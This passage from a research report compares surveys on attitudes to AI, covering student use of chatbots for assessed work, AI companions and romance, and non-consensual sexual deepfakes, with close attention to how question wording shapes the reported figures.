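One question asks what students have *ever* done, so yes answers accumulate over time, while the other asks what they *typically* consider acceptable. In November 2023 nobody had had ChatGPT for more than a year. By December 2025 a third-year student had had it for her whole degree, and a single lapse in her first term still counted. We would therefore expect reported use to rise somewhat above approval even if nobody's habits changed. There is a hint of this in the latest wave, where the share who had generated text with AI for any purpose during the academic year fell from 64% to 56%, while the share who had ever handed in unedited AI text rose.

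Even when the share of students who accept a use equals the share who practise it, they may not be the same students. In 2025, 8% had handed in unedited AI text and 6% thought this acceptable. Freeman concluded that a small proportion do so without being comfortable that it is right. From these figures, that proportion must be between 2% and 8% of students. In 2026, 12% had done it and 15% accepted it, so the share acting against their own view could be anywhere from 0% to 12%.

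Use rose from 53% to 88% in the same survey year that HEPI changed pollster and widened its definition of generative AI from tools that generate text to include those that generate images and other content. Both changes could have inflated the rise. The pollster and definition stayed the same the following year, when use rose another 6 points despite having little room left to grow.

It is also not entirely clear what students mean by "acceptable". They may be giving their own opinion of AI text or reporting what their university allows. University rules kept changing in these years, and one student in the 2025 wave summed up the local policy as "not banned but not advised". Students who answer according to the rules will seem to change their minds whenever the rules change.

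The share of students put off using AI by the risk of being accused of cheating fell from 53% in 2025 to 42% in 2026. The share put off because AI use is unfair to students who don't use it hardly changed, from 21% to 19%. In Bicchieri's account, fear of penalties helps sustain a norm, so the fall in the first figure may be an early sign that the norm is weakening. The fall is hard to interpret, though, because HEPI added three answer options to this question too, and several students in 2026 still described constantly worrying that a detector would flag work they had written themselves.

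### American teenagers and the missing third

The Pew Research Center asks younger students a similar question. In autumn 2023, it polled 1,453 Americans aged 13 to 17, and 13% had used ChatGPT for schoolwork (Pew Research Center, 2023). A year later, 26% had, according to Pew's *About a quarter of U.S. teens have used ChatGPT for schoolwork*.

Both waves also asked whether it was acceptable for students to use ChatGPT for researching new topics, solving maths problems and writing essays. The published shares saying yes were 69%, 39% and 20% in 2023, and 54%, 29% and 18% in 2024. A reader comparing the two reports would conclude that teenagers had turned sharply against ChatGPT in the year they took it up.

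The apparent drop between Pew's 2023 and 2024 figures comes from a change in how they were calculated. In both years, Pew asked only teenagers who had heard of ChatGPT about using it for schoolwork. The 2023 figures are shares of that group, but the 2024 figures are shares of all teenagers, including the 21% who had never heard of ChatGPT. Pew Research Center (2025) gives detailed results for both years as shares of those who had heard of it, which show no such drop.

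| Acceptable to use ChatGPT for (%) | Heard of it, 2023 | Heard of it, 2024 | All teens, 2023 | All teens, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researching new topics | 69 | 68 | 46 | 54 |
| Solving maths problems | 39 | 37 | 26 | 29 |
| Writing essays | 20 | 23 | 13 | 18 |

(The 2023 figures for all teenagers come from multiplying Pew's by the 67% who had heard of ChatGPT, and the 2024 maths figure for those who had heard of it comes from dividing by 79%.)

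Among teenagers who knew what ChatGPT was, approval hardly changed. The 3-point rise for essays could be due to chance in samples of about a thousand. Over the same year, the share of this group who had used it for schoolwork rose from 19% to 34%.

Among all teenagers, both approval and disapproval of writing essays with ChatGPT rose, with the share calling it unacceptable going from about 38% to 42%. Both rose because more teenagers had heard of ChatGPT and could form an opinion about it. Whether this counts as a change in the norm depends partly on the definition, because more teenagers held a view but there was little sign that the views themselves had changed.

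In Pew's 2024 data, 79% of teenagers who had heard a lot about ChatGPT thought it acceptable for research, against 61% of those who had heard a little. If familiarity caused this difference, approval would have risen by only about one point between 2023 and 2024, because the share who had heard a lot, among teenagers who had heard of ChatGPT, grew from about 34% to about 41%. Pew's series is too short and too coarse to detect a rise that small, so the flat approval rate doesn't refute the idea that familiarity increases approval. It does show that any such effect in the first two years was small compared with the growth in use.

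The level of approval is less certain than the trend. The Decoder's *Teens using ChatGPT for schoolwork has doubled since last year* reports the researchers' caution that parents may have been present while teenagers answered. Teenagers with a parent in the room have reason to say they disapprove of AI essays. If parents were present equally often in both autumns, this would lower reported approval in each without affecting the change.

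The 20% of American teenagers who accepted AI essays in Pew's 2023 survey cannot be compared with the 3% of British undergraduates who accepted unedited AI text in HEPI's survey that November. Pew's phrase "writing essays" can cover getting help with an essay. Pew also asked for a yes or no on each use, while HEPI asked students to tick whatever they accepted, and people tend to endorse more items when they have to answer every one.

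Pew polled teenagers again in the autumn of 2025 and found that 54% had used a chatbot for schoolwork (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026, *How Teens Use and View AI*). The question now covered any chatbot, with Copilot and Character.ai named as examples alongside ChatGPT, so the rise from 26% to 54% reflects both growth in use and a broader question. Only 10% of teenagers did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, while 21% did some of it that way and 23% a little.

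Pew Research Center (2026) published no results from that wave on what teenagers consider acceptable. Pew noted in several places that it was holding back other questions, so it may have asked about this and not yet released the answers. The American approval series so far has two data points, both from before most teenagers had used a chatbot for school.

Later figures on use also need to be checked for which group they describe. *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) put the share of teenagers using chatbots for these purposes at four in five. Two days later, NPR's *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (2026) gave a lower figure for chatbot use across both age groups. Both figures can be right only if tweens use chatbots much less than teenagers do, or if the four in five are a share of chatbot users. Neither figure can be treated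 as an update to Pew's 54%.

### What parents and college leaders count as cheating

In the same autumn 2025 survey, Pew asked the teenagers' parents whether they would be okay with their teen using a chatbot for schoolwork. Of all parents, 58% said yes, 23% said no, 15% were not sure, and the remaining 4% had not heard of chatbots. More parents (69%) were okay with their teen using one for entertainment.

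Parents may have taken "help with schoolwork" to mean tutoring or writing a whole essay, and Pew did not ask which. Many parents were also judging something they had not seen, since 51% said their teen used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did. Pew has asked parents this question only once, so the result provides a baseline but cannot show a trend.

AAC&U and Elon University's *Generative AI and higher education survey* (2025) polled leaders of American colleges in November and December 2024. It asked about a student who gets a detailed outline of a paper from AI and then writes the paper by following it. Imagining the Digital Future (2025), a research centre at Elon, reports that 51% of the leaders called this legitimate, 24% called it cheating and 25% were not sure.

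HEPI polled British students in the same weeks, and 50% thought it acceptable to use AI to structure their thoughts for assessed work. The countries and the wording differ, so the match may be a coincidence. But it suggests that the people in charge of the rules were about as divided on this middle ground as the students subject to them, and that the disagreement was not simply between permissive students and strict institutions.

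That division affects any count of cheating, because one leader in four would say a student who follows an AI outline is cheating and one in two would say she is not. Fifty-nine percent of the same leaders said cheating had increased on their campus since AI tools became widely available (21% a lot, 38% a little), but they were presumably applying these different definitions. Their answers describe what they believe is happening, and 22% said they didn't know.

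### How common teenagers think cheating is

In 2025, Pew came close to measuring a descriptive norm by asking teenagers how often, as far as they knew, students at their school used chatbots to cheat. Among all teenagers, 34% said extremely or very often and 25% said somewhat often, which add up to the 59% that McClain and colleagues report. Another 14% said rarely or never. Pew did not ask teenagers who were homeschooled or had not heard of chatbots. Among those it did ask, 67% said at least somewhat often.

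We can't use Pew's data to compare this with the share of teenagers who admit to cheating, as the Dartmouth survey did for AI-drafted essays. The Star's *More than half of teens use chatbots for schoolwork, survey finds* (2026) notes that Pew did not ask teenagers whether they had used chatbots to write essays or other assignments. The British figure of 12% who have handed in unedited text is not a substitute, because those respondents are older, live in another country and were answering about themselves.

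The two kinds of question also measure different things. "How often do students at your school cheat?" is about how often cheating happens across a whole school. If 50 pupils in a school of 1,000 each cheated once a week, there would be an average of ten cases every school day. A pupil there could truthfully answer "very often" even though 95% of the school never cheated. So the 59% shows neither that teenagers overestimate how many of their peers cheat nor that most of their peers do.

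Among teenagers who had used chatbots for schoolwork, 76% saw cheating around them. The implied figure for the rest is roughly 40%, but that group includes most of the teenagers Pew never asked. Users may know more about cheating because they have watched friends do it. They may also assume that others behave as they do, or find it comforting to think so.

This could be pluralistic ignorance, in which people misjudge what most others privately think. In 2024 more than twice as many teenagers called AI essays unacceptable as called them acceptable. A year later most said that AI cheating happened regularly at their school. A teenager who assumed that common behaviour was approved, as participants in the experiments on perceived commonness did, would conclude that her classmates don't mind AI essays. She would be wrong if most of them privately do mind.

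However, Pew has not asked teenagers what they think their classmates approve of, and the whole argument depends on that. Teenagers may be correct in thinking that many of their classmates cheat while knowing it is wrong. The British students who handed in text they did not consider acceptable in 2025 are a small, measured example of this.

The word "cheat" complicates any future comparison because calling something cheating also means judging that it breaks a rule. If the rule faded, teenagers might go on handing in the same AI text but stop calling it cheating, and Pew's 59% figure would fall. Pew would need to ask about a specific act, such as submitting a chatbot's essay unchanged, to tell whether behaviour or the norm had changed.

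In HEPI's surveys, 15% of students in 2025 and 14% in 2026 gave "because other students use AI" as a reason for using it themselves. Far more wanted to save time (45%) or improve their work (47%). Taken literally, these answers mean that peers influence about one student in seven, but people are bad at recognising this kind of influence on themselves. For example, few of the drivers who dropped a handbill on the littered garage floor would have given the litter as their reason.

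## Repeated surveys on AI companions

Using an AI companion is harder to define than handing in an essay written by a chatbot. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a bad day may not know whether that counts, and pollsters don't agree either. American polls between July 2025 and May 2026 put companion use at 4%, 14%, 16% and 27%. Most of the differences come from what the pollsters asked, so we can't infer a trend from these numbers.

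### Four per cent or twenty-seven

The highest figure is from Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), which classes 27% of adult internet users in the US as "AI companion users". Rainie and Husser (2026) ran the survey in May 2026 through the polling firm YouGov, which screened about 4,000 people. People counted as companion users if they used chatbots at least occasionally and had done at least one of seven things with them in the past six months, which included amusing themselves as well as romantic chat.

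Pew Research Center's 4% figure comes from February 2026, when it asked chatbot users whether they ever used chatbots "for companionship". *Young adults are leading the way in AI adoption* (AP-NORC, 2025) reports a July 2025 poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, in which 16% of adults had used AI for companionship. YouGov's own poll in spring 2026 found that 14% had talked with AI for company.

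The table compares the four polls by purpose. Elon's figures for each purpose are shares of its companion users, so the table multiplies them by 27% to give shares of all adult internet users. A dash means the pollster published no figure for that purpose.

| Used AI for (%) | Pew Research Center, Feb 2026 | Rainie and Husser, May 2026 | AP-NORC, July 2025 | YouGov, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
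| Entertainment | 25 | 18 | 30 | – |
| Emotional support or advice | 10 | – | – | – |
| Advice on personal matters | – | 10 | – | 25 |
| Discussing feelings | – | 9 | – | – |
| Sharing thoughts and experiences | – | 8 | – | – |
| Companionship | 4 | 5 (when lonely) | 16 | 14 |
| Roleplay | – | 5 | – | – |
| Romantic chat | – | 2 | – | – |
| Any of Elon's seven | – | 27 | – | – |

The Elon and Pew surveys found similar rates of chatbot use for company and advice, but differed on entertainment (18% in Elon, 25% in Pew). In Elon's survey, about 5% of internet users turned to a chatbot for company when lonely, compared with 4% in Pew's who used one for companionship. Elon found 10% for personal advice, and Pew found the same share for emotional support or advice. The 27% figure is much larger because it counts everyone who did any of the seven things, and entertainment was by far the most common.

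If entertainment no longer counted as a qualifying purpose, the share of internet users classed as companion users would fall from 27% to as low as 10%, or might not fall at all. Among the companion users, 66% ticked entertainment, but 38% ticked personal advice, so at most 62% can have qualified through entertainment alone. The published tables allow a tighter estimate for only one small group, the eighty or so people who use chatbots a few times a year. Their answers on the six other purposes add up to 56%, so at least 44% of them count as companion users only because they ticked entertainment.

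Many of the people Elon classed as companion users would reject the label. Asked to describe their relationship with AI, 45% said it was just a tool, like a search engine or calculator. One wrote that "the idea of it being anything personal is abhorrent to me". Another 38% called it mostly a tool with which they sometimes had friendly conversations, and 17% said it had become somewhat like a friend or confidante. Later in the same questionnaire, 31% answered yes when asked whether they considered AI a friend. That share was nearly double the 17%, presumably because the second question had no answer about friendly conversations with a tool.

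The gap between Pew and AP-NORC is harder to explain, since both recruit their panels by random sampling and both used the word "companionship". AP-NORC asked about AI in general, which could include a smart speaker, and reported whether people had *ever used* it. Pew asked whether people *ever use* chatbots. AP-NORC's broader question should produce higher figures throughout, and it did, with 60% against 42% for searching for information and 30% against 25% for entertainment. But the figure for companionship was four times as high in AP-NORC's poll, which was conducted seven months earlier. Many people may have tried talking to an AI for company and few kept it up. Another possible reason is that a few careless answers change a figure of 4% proportionally much more than one of 60%.

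Estimates of AI use for mental health vary as much. In August 2025, YouGov found that 4% of Americans had ever used AI-powered tools for mental health or emotional well-being. A month later, Verasight's *Roughly three-quarters have never turned to AI for mental-health support* (2025) reported that 22% had used AI for mental-health or emotional support, half of them in the past 30 days. Verasight let people choose between recent use, earlier use and no use, which may have made use easier to admit. The phrase "AI-powered tools" may also have made YouGov's respondents think of specialised therapy apps. But the wordings are similar enough that differences between the two firms' panels probably matter too.

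Use of companions has almost certainly grown, but these polls don't show how fast. Wang and Toscano (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Relationships*, reported that 1% of Americans under 40 had an AI friend in mid-2024. In Elon's 2026 survey, 31% of companion users called AI a friend, equivalent to about 8% of adult internet users. This eightfold difference is not a reliable measure of growth, because the 2024 question described a robot or virtual being designed to simulate human interaction and give emotional support, while in 2026 people could count ordinary ChatGPT.

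Elon also asked companion users how long they had been interacting with AI. Of these users, 34% said less than a year, 48% one to two years and 17% three years or more. The report presents these answers as the length of the relationships, but people may have used a chatbot for practical tasks, such as finding recipes, long before they told it anything personal. The question also leaves out anyone who had a companion and gave it up.

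Elon's data show how people arrive at companion use. Among daily chatbot users, 66% qualified as companion users, compared with 30% of those who use chatbots a few times a year. Of the companion users, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and only 8% had used Character.AI. So most of them never had to decide to get an AI companion, because they already had a chatbot for other things and at some point the conversation turned personal. An observer would not see the difference between this and other chatbot use, so it can spread without changing what people think others do.

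### Not for me, and probably bad for them

Most polls on AI romance ask what respondents would do themselves. In Verasight's *Few Americans would consider AI as a romantic partner* (2026), a May poll of 1,000 adults, 92% said they were unlikely to consider AI as a partner "if given the opportunity", and 88% said it was not likely at all. But people who rule out an AI partner for themselves may not object to others having one. Cheddar's *40% of US adults have used AI for work tasks*, an Associated Press story, quotes a young woman with no interest in AI companions who said she "totally" understood why people her age used them.

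Wang and Toscano's survey came closer to measuring disapproval. YouGov ran it for the Institute for Family Studies, an American think tank that promotes marriage, and asked 2,000 adults aged 18 to 39 how they felt about having an AI friend. One percent had one, 10% were open to it, 32% had mixed feelings or were unsure, and 57% were uncomfortable or against it.

The 57% combines respondents who chose "I am not comfortable with the idea and prefer human relationships", which is a matter of taste, with those who chose "I am against it for ethical or social reasons", which is a moral judgement. The share of young adults who morally objected to AI friendship in 2024 was therefore at most 57%, and probably a good deal lower.

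Respondents were more resistant to AI romance. Of those who were neither married nor living with a partner, 7% were open to an AI partner or had one, 22% were undecided and 71% were uncomfortable or against it. A quarter of the full sample thought it likely that AI girlfriends and boyfriends could replace real relationships. Young adults expected other people to be more accepting of AI romance than they were themselves.

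In June 2026, Pew asked 3,488 adults what chatbots do to *other* people who turn to them for support. Pew Research Center's *Do Americans think chatbots help or hurt people using them for loneliness* (2026) gives these answers:

| Chatbots' effect on people who use them for support (%) | With stress | With depression | With loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurt more | 29 | 36 | 39 |
| Help more | 22 | 17 | 19 |
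| Neither | 18 | 14 | 14 |
| Not sure | 31 | 33 | 27 |

This is a question about harm, and people can think a habit is harmful without thinking it is wrong. But if Strimling and colleagues are right that arguments about harm help to drive moral change, disapproval of companions would start with beliefs like these. Opinion is far from settled, since more than a quarter of adults had no view on any of the three. Adults under 30 were the likeliest to say that chatbots hurt lonely people (49%), even though they are also likelier than older adults to use chatbots for emotional support.

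People judge AI's effect on themselves more favourably than its effect on society. In Pew's February survey, 72% of chatbot users said chatbots neither helped nor hurt their relationships with other people, and 74% said the same about their happiness. Most of these users don't go to chatbots for company, so they are not the lonely people described in the June question. Among Elon's companion users, 77% often or sometimes felt better after talking with AI, and 16% felt worse. Yet a majority of the same people expected AI to deepen social isolation, and 59% preferred talking with friends or family, compared with 11% who preferred AI.

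A YouGov poll was much more favourable. Almost half of young adults across six economies expected AI romance to make people happier through emotional support in the next decade, according to Dawn's *Survey finds generational gap in attitudes to AI romance* (2026). YouGov asked about humanity's future happiness and mentioned a benefit in the question. The result is compatible with Verasight's 92%, because people may expect AI romance to make others happier without wanting it themselves.

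### Asking the same thing again

Of the pollsters covered here, only YouGov asked Americans the same questions about AI companions in both 2025 and 2026. In October 2025 it asked 5,484 adults whether they could ever form a deep emotional bond with an AI companion (*Do you think you could ever form a deep emotional bond*, 2025) and whether they could ever have a romantic relationship with one (*Do you think you could ever have a romantic relationship*, 2025). It repeated both questions around the start of April 2026.

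The questions about AI therapists start slightly earlier, with YouGov's August 2025 poll, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The last row of the table covers AI's effect on mental health in general.

| Question | Answer | 2025 (%) | Spring 2026 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could you form a deep emotional bond with an AI companion? | Definitely not | 61 (Oct) | 59 |
| Could you have a romantic relationship with one? | Definitely not | 81 (Oct) | 78 |
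| Would you work with an AI therapist instead of visiting one in person? | Uncomfortable | 68 (Aug) | 66 |
| How good is AI at therapy now, compared with professionals? | Worse | 58 (Aug) | 55 |
| How good will it be in a decade? | Worse | 51 (Aug) | 50 |
| How concerned are you that AI will worsen mental health problems? | Very concerned | 35 (June) | 43 |

(The October figures assume that YouGov listed the answers in the same order both times.)

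The first five rows show almost no change. Each moved one to three points towards acceptance, but the spring polls had about 1,100 respondents each and a margin of error of about 4 points, so chance could explain each shift. Fewer people said they would "definitely not" form an emotional bond with an AI, but the share who said they could, or already had, was 12% in October and 11% in April. For AI therapists, overall discomfort fell, but the share who were *very* uncomfortable rose slightly, from 47% to 49%.

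A slow change over six to eight months could be smaller than these polls' margins of error. If acceptance of AI romance were rising by two points a year, polls of this size would need several years to detect it. The results do rule out a jump like the 35-point rise in a single year that HEPI recorded for use of AI in assessed work.

In October, YouGov's *Do you think you could ever have an erotic or sexualized relationship* (2025) also asked about sex. The answers matched those on romance to within a point on every option, with 81% again choosing the firmest refusal. A person could want one without the other, so the match suggests that most respondents were rejecting any intimacy with a machine.

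Estimates of how many people have become attached also depend on the wording. In YouGov's April poll, 1% had formed a deep emotional bond with an AI companion. In Verasight's *Almost no one has bonded emotionally with an AI chatbot* (2025), 6% had at some time felt an emotional or romantic connection with a chatbot. In Elon's survey, 36% of companion users, or about 10% of internet users, felt emotionally connected to at least one AI tool.

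By contrast, the share of Americans who were very concerned that AI would make mental health problems worse rose from 35% in June 2025 to 43% in spring 2026. The margin of error for a difference between two polls of this size is roughly 5 or 6 points, so the 8-point rise is unlikely to be due to chance.

The rise fits the account of exposure in which later stories reveal a harm. Pew describes mid-2026 as a time of public debate and high-profile cases involving chatbots and mental health, and people who followed those cases had reason to worry more. But YouGov's question covers all of AI, including any effect of losing a job to AI or scrolling through AI videos. YouGov also found that Americans were increasingly likely to expect AI to harm society, so part of the 8-point rise may reflect more negative views of AI in general and have little to do with companions.

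Comfort with AI therapists held steady overall while concern rose. Among adults under 30, concern rose from 29% to 45% and comfort rose from 23% to 37%. A young person who has read about a chatbot encouraging someone's delusions may still prefer one to a six-month wait for a therapist. Rising concern in this group therefore doesn't show falling approval.

### When a partner has one

Surveys about infidelity are where pollsters have most directly asked whether intimacy with AI is wrong. In *How many Britons say they have ever cheated on a partner?*, YouGov asked Britons to classify twelve behaviours as cheating, not harmless but not cheating, or harmless. For romantic or sexual conversations with AI chatbots, 30% chose cheating, 41% chose not harmless but not cheating, and 10% chose harmless.

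| Behaviour by someone in a relationship (%) | Cheating | Not harmless, but not cheating | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending nudes to another person | 82 | 11 | – |
| Engaging directly with sexual content creators | 47 | 33 | 6 |
| Developing romantic feelings without acting on them | 40 | 44 | – |
| **Romantic or sexual conversations with AI** | 30 | 41 | 10 |
| Flirting | 26 | 50 | 17 |
| Fantasising about sex with someone else | 16 | 44 | 29 |

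Britons judge talking dirty to a chatbot much as they judge flirting with a person, though they are slightly more likely to call it cheating and less likely to call it harmless. About twice as many people call it cheating as call fantasising cheating, although neither involves another person. This suggests that it matters to them that the chatbot replies.

American figures are similar. Talker Research's *1 in 10 Americans have had a flirty conversation with AI* found that 24% of Americans thought flirting with AI was cheating. In a Kinsey Institute survey of single people, summarised in VICE's *People Are Cheating on Their Partners With AI*, nearly a third called sexting with an AI infidelity and 29% said the same of a romantic connection with one. But 72% objected to sexting with a human, about 40 points more. VICE's conclusion that bots are "just a step behind actual people" as a threat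 to relationships therefore understates the difference.

These answers may partly reflect acceptance of AI relationships rather than stigma, because people who call an AI romance infidelity are treating it as a rival relationship. Amanda Gesselman, who led the Kinsey study, says that people recognise real benefits in these technologies, including intimacy and support. If AI relationships became normal, more people might call them cheating, just as they would for relationships with humans. Partners might instead find them embarrassing, and not a betrayal, if they stayed ridiculous. A rise or fall in the 30% would therefore not be enough to show whether AI relationships were becoming more or less accepted.

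The infidelity questions also involve a promise to someone else. A widower who talks to a chatbot every evening has broken no promise, and his neighbours might pity him, mock him or think nothing of it. To measure stigma towards people with AI partners, a pollster would have to describe such a man and ask whether respondents would want him as a friend or colleague, or would let him look after their children. Asking the same questions about a man who lives alone with a dog would show how much of the reaction was to the chatbot rather than his loneliness.

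### Quiet acceptance or lasting stigma

These findings can be interpreted in two ways. In the first, companion use is becoming normal. People confide in chatbots, find it helpful and keep it to themselves, so they accept the behaviour much more than they admit in public. In the second, use spreads but the stigma remains. People use chatbots for comfort when they have nothing better, and still think it a poor way to live.

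The best evidence that people hide their use of AI for support is a RAND study of young people, reported by PureSource News. About 63% of those who used AI for mental-health support had told nobody they did so, although the vast majority found the advice helpful. In Elon's survey, 39% of companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people, and several wrote that they liked being able to talk without judgement.

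But a teenager who tells nobody that she asked ChatGPT about her depression may be concealing the depression rather than her use of a chatbot. Ryan McBain, a senior policy researcher at RAND, read the 63% figure that way, calling it sad that young people did not feel able to reach out to those around them. Counting the figure as evidence of stigma against AI would require knowing how many young people tell nobody after calling a helpline or searching the web for symptoms.

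Pew directly asked people who don't use chatbots whether fear of being judged was a reason, though the question covered all chatbots, not just companions. Just 3% called it a major reason and 11% a minor one, while 60% gave lack of interest as a major reason. This is fairly good evidence that using a chatbot carries little shame in itself, but weaker evidence about using one as a girlfriend.

The evidence for lasting stigma is strongest for romance. Refusal was near 80% or above in YouGov's and Verasight's polls and hardly changed over the winter of 2025–26. For emotional support, the first reading is more plausible, because a quarter of Americans had asked AI for advice on a personal matter by spring 2026 and the public is split or unsure about the effects. This difference would fit the account in which people learn to distinguish between uses.

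Three kinds of data would help to separate the two readings. Pollsters could start by testing for pluralistic ignorance. If people privately accept confiding in a chatbot, they should overestimate how much others disapprove of it, whereas their guesses should be about right if the stigma is real. The same survey could ask people how many others they think use companions. If companion use is hidden, people should underestimate it, unlike cheating, which students overestimate among their classmates.

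A list experiment would estimate how many people hide that they have turned to an AI out of loneliness. The pollster asks half the sample how many of four harmless activities they have done, and asks the other half the same question with "talked to an AI because I was lonely" added to the list. Nobody reveals which items they counted. If the first group averages 1.90 and the second 2.02, about 12% have talked to an AI because they were lonely. Subtracting the share who admit it when asked directly estimates the share who conceal it. However, if answers vary by about one item from person to person, two groups of 1,000 give a margin of error of roughly 9 points, which is useless for a behaviour that 4% admit to. Reducing the margin to 3 points would take around 8,500 people in each group.

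A panel study could follow people from before they first confide in a chatbot. If using one leads people to approve, they should become more approving after they start, while similar people who never start should not. If approval stays low among the new users, use is spreading without approval. Pew asked about use in February 2026 and harm in June, but it reported them from separate surveys of 5,119 and 3,488 people. Asking the same panel members both sets of questions, and repeating them a year later, would show whether the 4% who use chatbots for companionship think better of it than everyone else does.

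## Surveys on sexual deepfakes made without consent

Pollsters have asked more directly about sexual deepfakes than about AI companions. They have asked whether the act is harmful or acceptable, whether it should be a crime, and whether AI tools should be allowed to do it. Large majorities condemn it on every question. The share who don't ranges from about 4% to 25%, and much of that spread comes from how the questions are worded.

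### Ten countries in mid-2023

*Non-Consensual Synthetic Intimate Imagery* (Umbach, Henry and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest survey. YouGov questioned 16,693 adults in Australia, Belgium, Denmark, France, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland, South Korea, Spain and the United States in May and June 2023, about seven months before sexual deepfakes of Taylor Swift spread. Respondents read a short description of sexual deepfakes and said how familiar they were with the idea. Only 28.1% knew even a little about it, and more than half of the French, Mexican and Polish respondents had never heard of it. The survey is therefore a rare record of opinion before mass exposure.

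Respondents then rated whether each act on a list should be a crime, from −2 for a firm no to 2 for a firm yes. The list included acts involving real intimate images for comparison with deepfakes.

- Sharing a sexual deepfake of an ordinary person scored 0.68 points higher than viewing one. Viewing had the lowest average of all the acts.
- Paying someone to make a deepfake scored 0.33 higher than making it oneself.
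- Posting a real intimate image without consent scored 0.27 higher than sharing a deepfake, and secretly filming someone scored 0.56 higher than making one.
- Whether the victim was a celebrity or an ordinary person made a difference of only 0.03 for viewing and for paying a maker. The researchers had expected people to be more lenient when the victim was famous.

Respondents therefore cared more about what someone did with an image than about whether it was real, at least when it came to sharing it.

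Umbach and colleagues also asked how far respondents agreed that people "shouldn't get upset" if someone makes a digitally altered video of them, such as fake porn, without permission. On a scale of 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), national averages ranged from 1.4 in Denmark and Spain to 1.8 in Australia, South Korea and the United States. The median was 1 in every country, so at least half of respondents in each strongly disagreed.

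Countries where people knew more about sexual deepfakes were not clearly more lenient towards them. Dutch respondents knew the most and averaged 1.5, while Polish respondents knew the least and averaged 1.6. Ten countries are too few to rule out a weak link, but these results don't suggest that people become more lenient once they have heard of the practice.

In the same survey, 2.2% of respondents said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a sexual deepfake of them since they turned 18, and 1.8% said they had done one of these things to someone else. Both figures could be too low, since victims may not know that an image exists and perpetrators have reason to keep quiet, or too high, since careless answers inflate rare ones. The figure for making deepfakes also depends on the question. When asked about perpetration, 1.0% of respondents said they had made one. In a separate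 question, shown only to people familiar with deepfakes, 0.6% of the whole sample said they had made one of an ordinary person.

### When the person in the video is you

Brigham, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Violation of my body*, put the respondent in the victim's place. In December 2023 they showed 315 Americans short scenarios in which someone uses AI to make a synthetic video of "you". The researchers varied three things:

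- the maker, who was a stranger or an intimate partner;
- the act in the video, which was a sexual act, saying something or playing a sport;
- the maker's purpose, which was to harm, to entertain or to get sexual pleasure.

Respondents rated how acceptable it was to make such a video, share it privately or publicly, reshare it and seek it out. They were more accepting if the act was not sexual or the purpose was to entertain, so their objections depended on more than being imitated by AI. They also found seeking out a sexual video more acceptable than making or sharing one, which matches the low score for viewing in the ten-country survey.

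People who cared more about establishing consent before sex were less willing to accept making or sharing synthetic videos. This suggests they were applying an old rule about consent to a new technology. That would help explain why people in mid-2023 could condemn sexual deepfakes minutes after reading a description of them, while students had to work out from scratch what they thought of essay outlines written by a chatbot.

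Respondents gave two kinds of reason for their ratings, one about harm and the other about a right over their own image. One respondent imagined a partner making a sexual video for pleasure, saw no harm in it and wrote, "As long as it doesn't get shared I think it's ok". Another imagined a partner making one for entertainment and objected that "my body and how it looks belongs to me". Keeping the video private may remove an objection based on harm, but not one based on a right over one's own image.

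With 315 participants, the study can show which features of a case affect people's judgments, but it is weak evidence of how many Americans hold each view. People may also judge more strictly when they imagine themselves as the victim than when they think about a celebrity or a stranger.

### Harmful, but not objectionable

*Examining public attitudes to deepfakes* (Desroches, Hull et al., 2025) surveyed 1,700 people aged 16 and over in England and Wales in April 2025. The consultancy Crest Advisory did the research for the UK's Office of the Police Chief Scientific Adviser. The survey covered whether it is morally and legally acceptable to view, share, create or sell a sexual deepfake of someone who had not consented. About a quarter of respondents accepted these acts or were neutral. Of all respondents, 13% saw nothing wrong with creating and sharing such images, and 12% were neutral. Yet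 92% agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful.

At most 8% of respondents did not agree that sexual deepfakes are harmful, but a quarter accepted them or were neutral, and 13% saw nothing wrong with them. So at least 17% of respondents, about two-thirds of that quarter, called them harmful without objecting to them. Likewise, at least 5% of respondents called them harmful but saw nothing wrong with them.

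Someone can hold both views if they think the harm is slight. Most respondents believed that other crimes, such as phone theft, were more harmful than sexual deepfakes. A person who believes this may agree that a fake picture hurts the victim but expect the victim to get over it.

The 92% agreed with a statement about sexual deepfakes in general, while the question on acceptability included viewing them. A man may also see nothing wrong in looking at an image if he believes that the damage comes from spreading it. Brigham's respondent who didn't mind a video that stayed private reasoned in much the same way.

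Part of the overlap probably comes from the survey itself. The researchers reported moral and legal acceptability together, and only 14% of respondents knew of the current legislation on deepfakes. Someone who thought the images vile but did not know whether they were legal might well have chosen the neutral answer. Some people also tend to agree with any statement in a survey, and anyone who did so throughout would have counted as both seeing harm and accepting the act.

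A person can also object to a deepfake without seeing much harm in it. Thorn's *Deepfake Nudes & Young People* (2025) quotes a 13-year-old boy who said, "Of course it's wrong to make deepfake nudes but ultimately it's fake". Thorn, an American non-profit that works against child sexual abuse, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 between 27 September and 7 October 2024. Of these, 84% said that deepfake nudes of real people harm the person shown. The other 16% said that deepfake nudes don't harm the person or that it depends on the situation.

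Among young people who saw no harm, the most common reason, given by 28%, was that the image was fake or not real. Thorn also asked the 16% what would make them more likely to see harm. Forty per cent said it would matter if viewers believed the image was real, about a third if nobody could remove it from the internet, and 29% if someone shared it.

These answers suggest two ways opinion could change as sexual deepfakes become more common. If the images become more convincing, "it's only a fake" should become a weaker excuse. But if everyone assumes that any nude picture might be fake, more people may decide that victims have little to fear. A 16-year-old girl told Thorn that the panic disappears once everyone knows the image is a deepfake.

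The survey in England and Wales also gives reason to expect less from arguments about harm, which Strimling and colleagues see as a driver of moral change. Nearly everyone already agreed that sexual deepfakes are harmful, yet a quarter still did not object. People would therefore learn little from another campaign saying that the images do harm. Explaining how serious the harm is, or why viewing contributes to it, might do more. Acceptance was more common among men under 45 and people with misogynistic views, who may be less open to either argument.

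### What American teenagers see and think

In 2023 Thorn also asked 1,040 Americans aged 9 to 17 whether their friends or classmates had ever used AI tools to generate nudes of other children. Eleven per cent thought they had, and another 10% preferred not to say.

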